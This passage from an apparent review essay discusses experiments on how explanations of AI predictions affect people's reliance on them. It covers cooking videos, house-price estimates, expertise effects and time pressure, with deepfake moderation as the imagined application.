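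The opposite happened in the cooking experiment, where people with mismatched explanations followed the system less. They could see that the marked passages were unrelated to the question, and the correct answers confirmed their doubts. A random pattern over the words of a review is harder to recognise as nonsense.

An explanation may also be more useful if it shows people something they would otherwise miss. Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 people who estimated house prices. Some saw how much each feature had contributed to the model's estimate. Others also saw highlights on the features that gave the model information people usually lacked. When the model had such information, its estimate reduced people's average error by 6.0 percentage points with no explanation, 5.9 with the ordinary explanation and 6.9 with the highlights. For a deepfake tool, this would mean emphasising a flicker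 that examiners tend to overlook instead of a blurred chin they have already noticed. We can't tell how well this would work from a study of online participants estimating house prices.

Expertise can make people better or worse at using explanations. Specialists know what a real sign of disease or manipulation looks like, so they are better able to reject a bad explanation. But Nourani and colleagues cite an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which explanations helped people who were less familiar with the task, while more familiar people became too willing to accept the system's advice. The studies of trainee cardiologists and ophthalmologists can't isolate the effect of expertise, because they also differed in their images, models and explanations. A direct test would give the same videos and explanations to trainees and experienced specialists.

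Time pressure tends to increase reliance on advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people assessing tissue samples with AI moved their estimates further towards its suggestion when they had to work quickly. None of the experiments on cooking videos, heart scans or retinal photographs compared people with and without a deadline. Their results may therefore understate how often a moderator with three seconds per clip would accept a wrong prediction. The moderator would also have little time to check an explanation.
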